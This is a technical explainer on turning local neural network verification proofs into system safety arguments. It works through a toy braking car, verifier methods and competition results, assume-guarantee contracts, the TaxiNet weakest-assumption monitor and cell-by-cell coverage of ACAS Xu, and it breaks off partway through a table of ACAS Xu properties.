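# Building System Safety Arguments from Local Neural Network Proofs

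## What a local proof establishes and what a system safety claim needs

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that software or hardware meets its specification. Neural network verification applies them to trained neural networks, trying to prove that a network meets a specification for every input in a given set. Formal methods appeal to safety engineers because each test checks only one input, and a camera or radar can produce more inputs than anyone could test.

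A system safety claim is about a whole machine. The claim "this car will not hit an obstacle" depends on the car's sensor, software and brakes and on the road, and it must hold for as long as the car drives. A proof about a network can support such a claim only when combined with premises about the sensor, the physics and the code that actually runs. An example small enough to check by hand shows what those premises are.

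### The braking car

A car drives towards a stationary obstacle on a straight road. The true distance to the obstacle is x metres, somewhere between 1 and 100. A perception component, say a camera with its own neural network, produces an estimate of that distance, x̂. A small control network turns the estimate into a speed in metres per second:

v = ReLU(0.5x̂ − 1)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z): it leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The car holds the speed v for one second, after which the distance is x − v, and the cycle starts again. (Real cars do not reach a commanded speed instantly. This one does.)

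The safety claim is that the distance x stays greater than 0 at all times. Since the speed is never negative and does not change within a second, x is smallest at the end of each second, so it is enough to check x at those moments. The designer aims to preserve a slightly stronger condition, x ≥ 1, from each second to the next.

If the estimate is always exact, the design works. At 2 metres or less, the network commands a speed of zero and the car stands still. Above 2 metres, the new distance is x − (0.5x − 1) = 0.5x + 1, which is still more than 2. A car that starts at 100 metres moves to 51, 26.5 and then 14.25 metres, and keeps approaching 2 metres.

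### Networks, properties and certificates

A verifier treats a network as a function f from n input numbers to m output numbers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) writes each layer as V = ReLU(WU + B), where U contains the previous layer's values, W is the weight matrix and B is the bias vector. The car's control network has one input, one output, one weight (0.5) and one bias (−1).

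A property consists of an input region X and a condition ψ on the output. The network has the property if

for all u in X, ψ(f(u)) holds.

The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, researchers most often study local robustness, which requires a classifier to give the same answer for every input within a small distance ε of one sample. For control networks, properties can be stated in physical terms. For example, Katz and colleagues worked on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and proved that the advisory "clear of conflict" always appears when the other aircraft is far enough away.

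A local certificate is a proof that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in one bounded region. For the car, one such certificate is that v ≤ 5 for every x̂ from 10 to 12. The bound holds because the speed rises with the estimate and is exactly 5 when x̂ = 12.

### What a complete verifier returns

A verifier negates the property and searches for an input in X that violates ψ. If no such input exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds. If one exists, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and the verifier returns the input as a counterexample. If the engineer had asked for v ≤ 4.5 on the same region, the verifier could have returned x̂ = 12. Given enough time, a complete verifier always reaches either UNSAT or SAT, though in practice it may run out of time. An incomplete verifier is faster but may return "unknown".

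The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each is either active (it passes its value on) or inactive (it outputs zero), and once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved the general problem NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. Complete verifiers use three main methods to try to avoid checking most of the combinations.

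SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. Reluplex, an SMT method from 2017, extends the simplex algorithm for linear constraints. It allows ReLU constraints to be violated temporarily, repairs them one by one, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repair doesn't resolve the violation. Earlier dedicated tools could handle only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Mixed-integer programming instead adds a variable that can only be 0 or 1 for each undecided ReLU and uses an optimisation solver on the whole problem.

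Most of the strongest current tools use branch-and-bound. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes it, the verifier quickly computes bounds on the output. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem by dividing the input region or fixing the state of an undecided ReLU. It repeats this on each part until it has certified all of them or found a counterexample.

In the car example, with an exact estimate, the condition to keep is x̂ − v ≥ 1. For x̂ from 1 to 4, interval arithmetic, a crude way of computing bounds, gives v between 0 and 1, so its lower bound on x̂ − v is 1 − 1 = 0. This is too low to prove the property, even though the property is true, because the bound combines the lowest distance with the highest speed, and these never occur together. Splitting the region at 2, where the ReLU switches on, gives tighter bounds. From 1 to 2, the speed is 0, so x̂ − v is at least 1. From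 2 to 4, the speed is at most 1, so x̂ − v is at least 2 − 1 = 1. The property therefore holds on the whole region.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. The CROWN family of methods replaces each undecided ReLU with straight lines above and below it, which keeps track of how the output depends on the input. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the upper line as u/(u − l) · (z − l) for a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u. Here l = −0.5 and u = 1, so v ≤ (x̂ − 1)/3. Then x̂ − v is at least (2x̂ + 1)/3, which is at least 1 whenever x̂ ≥ 1, so one pass is enough and no split is needed. How to balance quickly computed bounds against the number of splits remains an open research topic. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) reports large speedups over mixed-integer verification from tightening bounds on both sides during the search.

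The best evidence of how large a network these tools can handle comes from the annual competition VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,618 queries about 553 networks. Eleven teams entered, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight for the previous year. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries within 116 seconds each, whereas the original runs took from seconds to days and some never finished. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Yet on 60 deliberately hard robustness queries the best tool solved only 63.3%, and on two vision transformers with under 80,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN solved 61.5%. Parameter count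 is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Architecture, training method, the width of the input region and hardware all matter. Vorobyov and Ilyushin identify GPU memory as the practical limit for bound-propagation tools.

The tool ACT claimed to have verified all 200 vision transformer properties, but this result deserves suspicion. The benchmark's designers warn that it may fail to expose unsound tools because they removed most cases with known counterexamples. On other benchmarks in the competition, the organisers scored ten of ACT's answers as incorrect or as lacking a counterexample. NeuralSAT gave 94 such answers, and even α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark that its own team had designed to contain hidden counterexamples.

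Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking an UNSAT answer takes a proof that a second program can verify. The competition does not yet require such proofs, though Ladner and colleagues name them as a longer-term goal. The tools' UNSAT answers also carry different guarantees. SobolBox's developer describes its UNSAT answers as "high-confidence but unsound", and NNV has a mode with only probabilistic guarantees. Anyone judging a safety argument should therefore ask which tool and mode produced each verdict.

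### Four things one certificate leaves open

Suppose the certificate for the car is correct, so v ≤ 5 for every x̂ from 10 to 12. If the true distance is also between 10 and 12, the car is at least 5 metres from the obstacle at the end of the second. The certificate leaves four matters open.

1. Inputs outside the region. At x̂ = 40 the network commands 19 metres per second, and the certificate puts no limit on it.
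2. Behaviour over many steps. From a true distance between 10 and 12, with an exact estimate, the car is between 6 and 7 metres away one second later. It has left the certified region and will not come back.
3. Whether x̂ matches x. If the true distance is 4 and the estimate is 12, the network commands 5 metres per second and the car hits the obstacle. The certificate holds throughout.
4. Whether the deployed code is the verified network. If a build error ships an older version with v = ReLU(1.1x̂ − 1), then at 10 metres the car drives at 10 metres per second and reaches the obstacle within the second.

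How much of the coverage gap one can close depends on the operating domain, the set of states and environmental conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the car, this is every distance from 1 to 100 metres, plus whatever the designer assumes about weather, road and obstacles. ACAS Xu has five inputs, all physical quantities, so a box can cover a meaningful share of its domain. Each VGG16 proof, however, concerns changes to the pixels of an image with 150,528 input values, and no collection of such boxes comes close to covering what a camera might see.

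The trouble with many steps arises because the car runs in a closed loop, a repeating cycle of sensing, network decision and physical response in which each decision changes the next input. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, observe that most verification work still treats networks "in isolation", and they run a separate competition for closed-loop systems. One of its benchmarks is a more complex version of the braking car. A network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's acceleration when the car ahead suddenly slows down, and the tools must prove that the gap stays above a safe distance for five seconds, or 50 decisions. The starting conditions are narrow, with the controlled car's speed between 30 and 30.2. Such a proof goes much further than a single certificate, but it covers only five seconds, and the network receives the true gap and speeds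 rather than a camera's estimates.

The two kinds of competition overlap a little. The network files in VNN-COMP's cersyve benchmark include both the dynamics and the control policy, so an ordinary verifier can check whether any step leaves the safe set across a whole bounded state space. Three tools solved all 12 queries, which cover systems with two to six state variables.

Engineers can limit the mismatch between x̂ and x with a perception contract, which maps each true state to the set of estimates that the perception component may return. Each set must be small enough that the system stays safe for every estimate in it. For the car, the contract has to rule out an estimate of 12 when the true distance is 4. A proof about the control network provides no evidence about whether the real camera satisfies the contract.

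The deployment gap remains even when the correct network file is shipped. Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Ladner and colleagues had to change their competition's rules because of this difference. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be counted as correct. In 2026 a counterexample had to satisfy the specification exactly when the organisers ran it in one fixed software environment. They classified separately those that met the output condition only to within 10⁻⁴, and they concede that borderline cases can still change with the details of execution. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from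 the aviation, rail and car industries, leaves implementation out of scope but lists floating-point effects and unpredictable response times as concerns.

How much rounding matters depends on the system. For the braking car, an error of 10⁻⁴ metres per second shifts the position by a tenth of a millimetre in one step, and the design has a margin of one metre. ACAS Xu has no such margin in its output, because it issues the advisory with the lowest score. When two scores nearly tie, a tiny error can change which advisory it issues.

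### From certificates to a system argument

Engineers cannot settle some premises before the car is on the road, such as whether today's fog has pushed the camera outside its contract. For these, they add a runtime monitor, a check made during operation that triggers a fallback when an assumption of the proof appears to fail. The car's monitor could compare successive distance estimates, which should fall by 10 metres when the car drives 10 metres. This check catches sudden errors but misses constant ones. If the estimate is always 8 metres too long, it is 22 metres when the car is 14 metres from the obstacle. After the car drives 10 metres, the estimate is 12 metres, so it has fallen by the correct amount and the monitor detects no error. The car is now 4 metres from the obstacle, and the network commands 5 metres per second.

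All of this goes into a safety case, which is a structured written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Certificates are evidence for particular steps in that argument.

The work starts from the system claim rather than the verifier. An engineer first derives what each network must guarantee, given stated assumptions about the other components (assume-guarantee reasoning), then divides the operating domain into cells and certifies the network on each cell. To cover the closed loop, the engineer follows the cells through the dynamics and shows that no single step leaves the safe set, which extends the result to unlimited time. Perception needs a contract and tests of it. Image networks also need a proof over the outputs of a generative model, a network that produces images from a few variables. Where a property holds on only part of a region, the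 engineer computes which part. The last steps are to add monitors, estimate the remaining risk and assemble the safety case.

Starting from the claim also saves effort, because it shows how tight the certified bound has to be. The certificate v ≤ 5 is tighter than the car needs. At a true distance of 10 metres or more, any speed up to 9 keeps x ≥ 1, so proving v ≤ 9 would be enough.

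## Deriving what each network must guarantee

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) proposed joining network proofs to system proofs through contracts. A contract states what a component guarantees and what it assumes about the rest of the system.

In one example, an emergency braking system uses a camera network to classify traffic lights. The vehicle must stop within 3 seconds whenever the light is red. This system property splits into two claims: the brakes and vehicle stop within 3 seconds whenever the network outputs "red", and the network outputs "red" whenever the light is red. A model checker, a program that explores every state of a finite model, can prove the first claim. For the second, a clustering algorithm groups similar training images, and a verifier such as Reluplex is used to prove that every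 input within some distance of a cluster's centre gets the same label as the centre. Together, the proved regions form the network's contract.

They proved 177 such regions on the ACAS Xu networks. In 125 of them the network never gives a wrong label, and in the other 52 it never gives one particular wrong label. The contract guarantees nothing outside these regions, so they suggest adding runtime monitors. The regions also come from where the network happens to behave consistently, and nothing ensures that those are the regions the system needs. Five years later, the same researchers and Ravi Mangal instead computed the requirement on the network from the rest of the system.

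### The basic rule

Both projects use assume-guarantee reasoning. The triple ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that whenever component M is part of a system that satisfies the assumption A, that system also satisfies the property P. If the assumption is simply "true", M guarantees P in any surroundings. The basic rule is:

if ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩

where M₁ ∥ M₂ is the two components running together. For the braking car, M₁ is the control network plus the car's motion, M₂ is the camera plus its perception network, P is x ≥ 1, and A is some condition on the estimates.

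*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) gives a short proof of the rule for communicating programs. Suppose M₁ ∥ M₂ could violate P. Take the sequence of events that ends in the violation and keep only the events in which M₂ takes part. M₂ can produce the remaining sequence, so that sequence satisfies A. But then M₁ violated P while A held, which contradicts ⟨A, M₁, P⟩.

The converse also holds. If the whole system is safe, then some assumption A always works, because M₂ itself can serve as A. Using M₂ doesn't help in practice, since A is meant to stand in for a camera and network that nobody can analyse directly. Useful assumptions are much simpler than M₂, and the difficulty is finding one that is still strong enough to prove the system safe.

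### The weakest assumption for the braking car

The best candidate is the weakest assumption, the least restrictive condition on M₂ under which the system is safe. For the car, algebra is enough to find it. Start from a true distance x ≥ 1. One second later the distance is x − v, and the design needs this to be at least 1:

x − v ≥ 1
⇔ ReLU(0.5x̂ − 1) ≤ x − 1
⇔ 0 ≤ x − 1 and 0.5x̂ − 1 ≤ x − 1
⇔ x̂ ≤ 2x

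The condition 0 ≤ x − 1 is redundant because x ≥ 1 already. So the car preserves x ≥ 1 in one step exactly when the estimate is at most twice the true distance.

Only overestimates are dangerous. A camera that always returns zero satisfies the assumption, although the car never moves. If the car must also reach a destination, that property needs a separate proof. The permitted overestimate shrinks as the car approaches the obstacle, from 100 metres at a distance of 100 metres to 1 metre at a distance of 1 metre. A camera that always reads 8 metres too long is therefore harmless until the car is less than 8 metres away. A requirement of "average error below 2 metres" would be stricter than necessary far from the obstacle and could still allow dangerous overestimates close to it.

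The weakest guarantee depends on the property. If the designer dropped the one-metre margin and required only x > 0, the same algebra would give x̂ < 2x + 2. At 4 metres, this allows any estimate below 10, whereas requiring x ≥ 1 allows estimates only up to 8.

The assumption about the camera also determines what the control network must guarantee. When the estimate was exact, certifying v ≤ 9 was enough for estimates from 10 to 12. If the camera may return up to twice the true distance, the obstacle could be only 6 metres away when the estimate is 12, so the speed must be at most 5. In general, the control network must satisfy v ≤ 0.5x̂ − 1 for estimates above 2 and v = 0 below that. The car's network meets this bound with no margin. A better camera, with x̂ ≤ 1.2x, would allow a speed of 9 at an estimate of 12, because the obstacle would then be at least 10 metres away. Engineers can therefore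 choose whether to put the stricter requirement on the camera network or the control network.

### When components depend on each other

Suppose the camera satisfies x̂ ≤ 2x only while x ≥ 1, because at closer range the obstacle fills the image. The camera's guarantee then depends on the controller keeping x ≥ 1, and the controller's guarantee depends on the camera keeping x̂ ≤ 2x. The basic rule does not allow this circularity, as *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) points out.

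The argument is still sound here, by induction over time. The car starts with x ≥ 1. If x ≥ 1 at the start of some second, the estimate is good enough in that second, so x ≥ 1 at the start of the next one.

Circular arguments do not always work. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) describes two processes, one that repeatedly copies d into c and another that repeatedly copies c into d. Both variables start at 0. Each process keeps its own variable at 0 as long as the other does, and it follows that both stay at 0 forever. Each process also ensures that its variable eventually equals 1 if the other variable eventually does, but neither variable ever becomes 1.

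The difference is that "always 0" is a safety property, so it can fail only at a definite moment. The first process to break its guarantee would have to do so while its assumption still held, which is impossible. "Eventually 1" can fail without any such moment. For the car, x ≥ 1 is a safety property, whereas "the car eventually reaches its destination" is not.

Even for safety properties, circular reasoning is sound only under certain conditions. Abadi and Plotkin, in *A Logical View of Composition*, prove a circular rule by induction on the length of a run, provided that the two guarantees constrain separate processes. Without that condition, both guarantees could be the same statement M, and "M holds if M holds" does not prove M. The contract must also be stronger than "the assumption implies the guarantee", which counts as true for a run in which the component breaks its guarantee first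 and its surroundings break the assumption later. Abadi and Lamport therefore require the guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption.

Maier (2003) proved in *Compositional circular assume-guarantee rules cannot be sound and complete* that any compositional circular rule that never gives a wrong answer must fail to prove some safe systems safe. A system may therefore be safe even if a circular proof attempt fails.

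### Mismatches at the interface

The rule uses A twice, once as what M₁ needs and once as what M₂ delivers, and it works only if A means the same thing both times. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues more generally that contracts are not enough if the interface does not preserve the meaning of what passes through it. The braking car can crash in three ways even if each component satisfies its contract as that component's engineers understood it.

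Mismatched units are the obvious case. If the camera's software returns distances in feet, at 4 metres it correctly returns 13.1, which is well within twice the true distance in feet. The control network then treats 13.1 as metres and commands 5.6 metres per second. Such errors are easy to make with neural networks because engineers usually rescale the inputs. One of the 2018 contracts for ACAS Xu covers all inputs within a distance of 0.28 from the point (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33). The five coordinates are rescaled values of a range, two angles and two speeds, and somebody has to convert them before comparing them with any other component's guarantee. *Vehicle* (2024) calls this problem the embedding gap.

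The range of estimates that the control network must handle is easier to overlook. Its certificates have to cover every estimate that the contract x̂ ≤ 2x permits. The true distance is between 1 and 100 metres, but the contract allows an estimate of 200 when the obstacle is 100 metres away, and it allows estimates below 1 at any true distance. An engineer could miss these cases by certifying the network only for estimates from 1 to 100.

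Timing can break the argument even if every estimate is exact. Suppose each camera estimate is one second old when the controller uses it. The car starts 100 metres from the obstacle and moves to 51 metres. It then uses the old value of 100, drives at 49 metres per second and reaches 2 metres. In the next second it uses the old value of 51, commands 24.5 metres per second and hits the obstacle. Checking each estimate against the distance when the image was taken would have shown no error. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) deals with this by adding an update period to the triple. If p holds at the start of a period, the component guarantees q until the period ends. For the car, the contract must refer to the distance when the controller uses the estimate, so it must include the camera's delay.

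### Computing the weakest assumption

Algebra is of little use for a more complicated controller, but if the model is finite, a program can derive what the network must guarantee. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) adapted an existing algorithm to systems that use networks for perception. They tried it on TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway.

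TaxiNet's 24-layer network takes a camera image and returns the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its heading error in degrees. A controller then steers the aircraft left, right or straight ahead. An industry partner supplied two safety limits: the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35° of its direction.

The researchers model only the controller and the aircraft's motion, leaving out the camera and the network. In the coarsest version, the aircraft is left of centre, near the centre (within 2.7 metres) or right of centre, and it points left, roughly straight or right. That makes nine possible true states and nine possible estimates. The model is a labelled transition system, a set of states connected by labelled events. The events include "actuals" (updates of the true state), estimates and steering commands. Any estimate can occur in any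 state, however wrong. If every estimate is correct, the model never violates either limit.

The algorithm has six steps:

1. Compose with the error automaton. Run the model beside an automaton that enters an error state as soon as the model violates the property. (For TaxiNet, the researchers built the error states directly into the model of the aircraft's motion.)
2. Hide internal actions. Remove the labels from all events that do not cross the interface, such as steering commands. Only actuals and estimates stay visible.
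3. Propagate errors backwards. If an unlabelled event or an actual leads from some state to the error state, treat that state as an error too, and repeat. Perception cannot block these events, so its last chance to prevent the error is the estimate before them.
4. Determinise. After the hiding step, the same visible events may lead to several different states. Merge these into one, and if any of them is an error, treat the merged state as an error. A sequence that might be unsafe thus counts as unsafe.
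5. Complete. Wherever the model has no transition for some event, add one to a harmless extra state. The model never performs these events, so there is no reason to restrict them.
6. Remove the error state and every transition into it. What remains is the weakest assumption, an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences of actuals and estimates that keep the system safe.

An aircraft that is right of centre and pointing right leaves the taxiway if it goes straight and exceeds 35° if it steers right. Any estimate that makes the controller do either of these leads to an error after one hidden command. Backward propagation moves the error to just after the estimate, and the last step deletes that estimate, leaving only estimates that make the controller steer left. The same reasoning was used in the algebra for the car, to get from "the new distance is below 1" back to "the estimate is above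 2x".

The proof that the result is the weakest assumption relies on actual and estimated values strictly alternating, so the model does not cover a camera that skips a frame.

### Reading off local specifications

The result is a condition on whole sequences, but most test sets for vision networks consist of single labelled images. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore extract simpler conditions from the automaton produced by step 4. For each state with transitions to the error state, their procedure forbids the estimates on those transitions. Each transition leading into such a state carries an actual, which gives the condition that if the system's true state is that actual, the estimate must be one that is not forbidden.

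For the aircraft that is right of centre and pointing right, the extracted specification applies when the true distance is between 2.7 and 8 metres and the true heading error is between 11.66° and 35°. The network may then return any of these:

- a distance within 2.7 metres of the centre, with a heading error above 11.66°
- a distance from 2.7 to 8 metres, with a heading error between −11.67° and 11.66°
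- a distance from 2.7 to 8 metres, with a heading error above 11.66°

So the network may mistake a large offset for a small one, or a large heading error for a small one, but not both at once. This is more lenient than ordinary accuracy testing, which would count either mistake alone as an error. People can also read and dispute the requirement, and the industry partner was using such specifications to help write requirements for the network.

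If the camera and network together satisfy all the local specifications, they satisfy the weakest assumption, so the whole system is safe by the basic rule. Passing a test on many images is much weaker evidence than this theorem requires, because the specifications must hold for every image the camera could produce.

### A monitor built from estimates alone

An obvious use for the weakest assumption is as a runtime monitor that stops the aircraft when an estimate violates it. The trouble is that the assumption refers to the true state, which the aircraft doesn't know. (If it did, it would not need the network.) Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore ran the algorithm again with only the estimates visible. Hiding more events always makes the assumption at least as restrictive, and it can leave an assumption that no sequence satisfies. For TaxiNet it left a usable one, and they computed it at several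 resolutions:

| Intervals for distance from the centre line | States in the model | States in the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

The assumptions are small enough to run on board, but computation time is a concern. Going from 51 to 101 intervals made the computation 28 times slower, and this system has only two state variables.

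The monitor can check estimates without knowing the true state because each command in the model has exactly one effect and the aircraft starts in a known position. The past estimates determine the past commands, and these determine where the aircraft is now, so the monitor in effect tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning. The seven states of the smallest monitor match the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach without an error. The monitor's guarantee holds only as long as the real aircraft moves as the model predicts. A gust of wind or a wrong starting position could make it approve a dangerous estimate.

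PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, confirmed that the monitored model never violates either limit. To estimate how often the monitor would stop the aircraft, the researchers used the network's error rates on 11,108 images and the probabilistic model of perception from *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). For both versions of the network they tried, the chance of violating the assumption tends to 1 as the horizon grows, though it rises much more slowly for the more accurate version.

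The error rates in their published code show why. When the aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight, about 29% of estimates make the controller steer right. The aircraft is then right of centre and pointing right, where about 26% of estimates fall outside the three permitted answers. This sequence alone gives the monitor a nearly 8% chance of tripping within two estimates. Any monitor will eventually trip if the risk at each step does not fall toward zero, so how fast the probability of tripping rises during one taxi run matters more than its limit of 1. Stopping is acceptable for an aircraft on a taxiway but would not be for one in the air.

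### The premise about the network

Păsăreanu and colleagues proved that the controller and aircraft are safe if the estimates satisfy the assumption. They did not prove that TaxiNet's estimates satisfy it, which they consider infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody has a precise mathematical model of the camera and everything that might affect its images. So only one of the basic rule's two premises is proved, and the monitor makes up for the other by stopping the aircraft when the assumption fails.

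For control networks with a few physical inputs, a verifier can supply the missing premise. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, do this for a simulated car in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, the position sensor is off by at most 0.25, and the car must never leave the road. The network receives the current reading s and the previous reading s′ and returns a change of velocity, c. Its specification is:

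if |s| ≤ 3.25 and |s′| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2s − s′| < 1.25

The numbers in the specification follow from the system. Substituting the specification into the equations of motion cancels the old position and velocity. The next position then depends only on the change in wind (at most 1), twice the current sensor error (at most 0.5), the previous sensor error (at most 0.25) and the network's deviation (less than 1.25). These sum to less than 3. Sensor error adds at most 0.25, so the next reading is below 3.25 and the specification applies again in the next step. Like the earlier circular argument, this one is sound by induction.

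The verifier Marabou proves that the trained network meets the specification. A theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then confirms that any network meeting it keeps the car on the road forever. Earlier work joined the two proofs by hand. Daggitt and colleagues instead write the specification once, in a language called Vehicle, and translate it automatically for both tools. This removes one way for the two tools' versions to differ, but the argument now also depends on the translator being correct. For two of the four theorem provers it supports, their system also records a hash (a fingerprint) of the verified network file, so it can detect if someone swaps the file.

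Combining contracts takes more work as the number of components grows. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) automates it for contracts in a particular temporal logic by eliminating the variables that only connect components. In the braking car example, x̂ is such a variable. Combining "x̂ ≤ 2x" with "if x ≥ 1 and x̂ ≤ 2x, the next distance is at least 1" and eliminating x̂ leaves "if x ≥ 1, the next distance is at least 1". A related operation, the quotient, computes the contract of a missing component, which an engineer needs before training a network.

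None of this supplies the premise for a camera. One approach is to write a perception contract, as *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) does, and then test the real camera against it. But Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, object that a contract doesn't measure how safe the system is when the network sometimes breaks it. They found that TaxiNet puts the heading in the correct band for 91.25% of images in bright light but only 53.87% in the dark. The local specifications would permit some of those wrong answers, so the violation rate may be lower than the error rate. But the basic rule requires a violation rate of zero, which is very unlikely. *ScenicProver* (2025) therefore attaches to each contract a probability that the system satisfies it.

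## Covering a low-dimensional operating domain with verified cells

A network has to meet its specification everywhere in the operating domain, and a single query over the whole domain is often too hard for a verifier. Engineers therefore divide the domain into cells, usually boxes, and obtain a local certificate for each one. The procedure has six steps:

1. Bound the domain. Write down the lowest and highest value of every input, including all the estimates that the contracts allow.
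2. Divide it into cells, with neighbouring cells sharing their edges.
3. Run the verifier on each cell.
4. Split each undecided cell and try again, down to some minimum width. It also pays to split cells with counterexamples, since most of such a cell may be fine.
5. Record the failures, meaning the smallest cells that still have a counterexample or no verdict. Another part of the system has to deal with them.
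6. Check for gaps. The proved cells and the recorded failures must together fill the domain.

With one input, checking for gaps only requires sorting the cells and confirming that each starts no later than the previous one ends. With several inputs, the easiest method is to create cells only by cutting a box in two and keeping both halves, because the pieces then always fill the original box. If one cell covers x̂ < 2 and the next covers x̂ > 2, the edge at x̂ = 2 is uncertified. Rounding can open similar gaps when software rescales each cell's edges separately.

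### The braking car in eight cells

Suppose the camera's contract is that the estimate is always within 0.5 metres of the true distance. True distances from 1 to 100 metres then give estimates from 0.5 to 100.5. When the estimate is x̂, the obstacle may be only x̂ − 0.5 metres away, though never less than 1 metre. To leave at least 1 metre after each second, the network must satisfy

v ≤ max(0, x̂ − 1.5)

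The crudest way to prove this for a cell is to bound the speed and the limit separately, then check that the highest speed does not exceed the lowest limit. Both rise with the estimate, so in a cell from a to b the highest speed occurs at b and the lowest limit at a. For cells above 2 metres, the proof succeeds if 0.5b − 1 ≤ a − 1.5, or b ≤ 2a − 1.

From 0.5 to 2 metres the speed is zero, so one cell is enough. A cell that starts at 2 can extend to 3, the next to 5, and so on, which gives eight cells with edges at 0.5, 2, 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, 65 and 100.5. If all the cells after the first had equal width, they could be at most 1 metre wide, because the cell starting at 2 cannot extend past 3, and the domain would need 100 cells.

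An automatic procedure isn't given the best edges in advance. If it starts with the whole range and keeps halving undecided cells, it needs 29 checks and ends with 15 cells. Some of the extra splits result from where the midpoints happen to fall. For example, the cell from 50.5 to 100.5 fails because its highest speed is 49.25 and its lowest limit is 49.

This method needs the network's speed to stay below the limit by some margin. Under the weakest assumption, x̂ ≤ 2x, the limit above 2 metres was 0.5x̂ − 1, which is exactly the speed the network commands. The highest speed in a cell would then always exceed the lowest limit, however narrow the cell, so no finite number of cells would prove the property. A verifier that tracks how the speed and the limit both depend on the estimate avoids this problem for the car. On larger networks its bounds are loose too, so cells still have to shrink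 where the margin is small.

The designer can use recorded failures to repair a faulty network. Suppose training had produced v = ReLU(0.5x̂ − 0.5). This network exceeds the limit for estimates between 1 and 2 metres and exactly meets it at 2. The procedure would find counterexamples such as x̂ = 1.5, and with separate bounds a small interval just above 2 would stay undecided after any number of splits. The designer could retrain the network, or add a rule that the speed is zero whenever the estimate is below 2.1 metres. With that rule, ten cells cover the rest of the range.

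### How the number of cells grows

Dividing each of n inputs into k intervals gives kⁿ cells. One hundred intervals on each of five inputs give 10¹⁰ cells. At a millisecond per cell, one processor would take 116 days to verify them, but the cells are independent, so a thousand processors could finish in under three hours. A 28 × 28 greyscale image has 784 pixels, and just two intervals per pixel give 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. Adaptive splitting saves a lot of work where margins are wide, but not enough to make covering that many cells feasible.

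Covering a domain cell by cell is therefore realistic for networks with a handful of physical inputs. The standard example is ACAS Xu.

### What the ACAS Xu proofs cover

ACAS Xu can give a drone five advisories about another aircraft, the intruder: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5° per second) or strong (3° per second) turn to the left or right. Its developers computed a large table that gives each advisory a score in each state, and the system issues the advisory with the best score. The state consists of the distance to the intruder, two angles, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

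The table takes over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics. The 45 prototype networks approximate it in under 3 megabytes. Each network covers one of nine separation times and one of five previous advisories, and takes the remaining five variables as inputs.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of these networks. One of them covers the full range of all five inputs, so its region can serve as the domain for working out how much the others cover:

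| Property | Result | Share of the domain |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 1 in 5,000 |
| If the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 networks | 1 in 40 million |
| If the intruder is at least 12,000 feet away, not ahead, and on a nearly opposite heading, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 network | 1 in 2,000 |
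| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | All of it |

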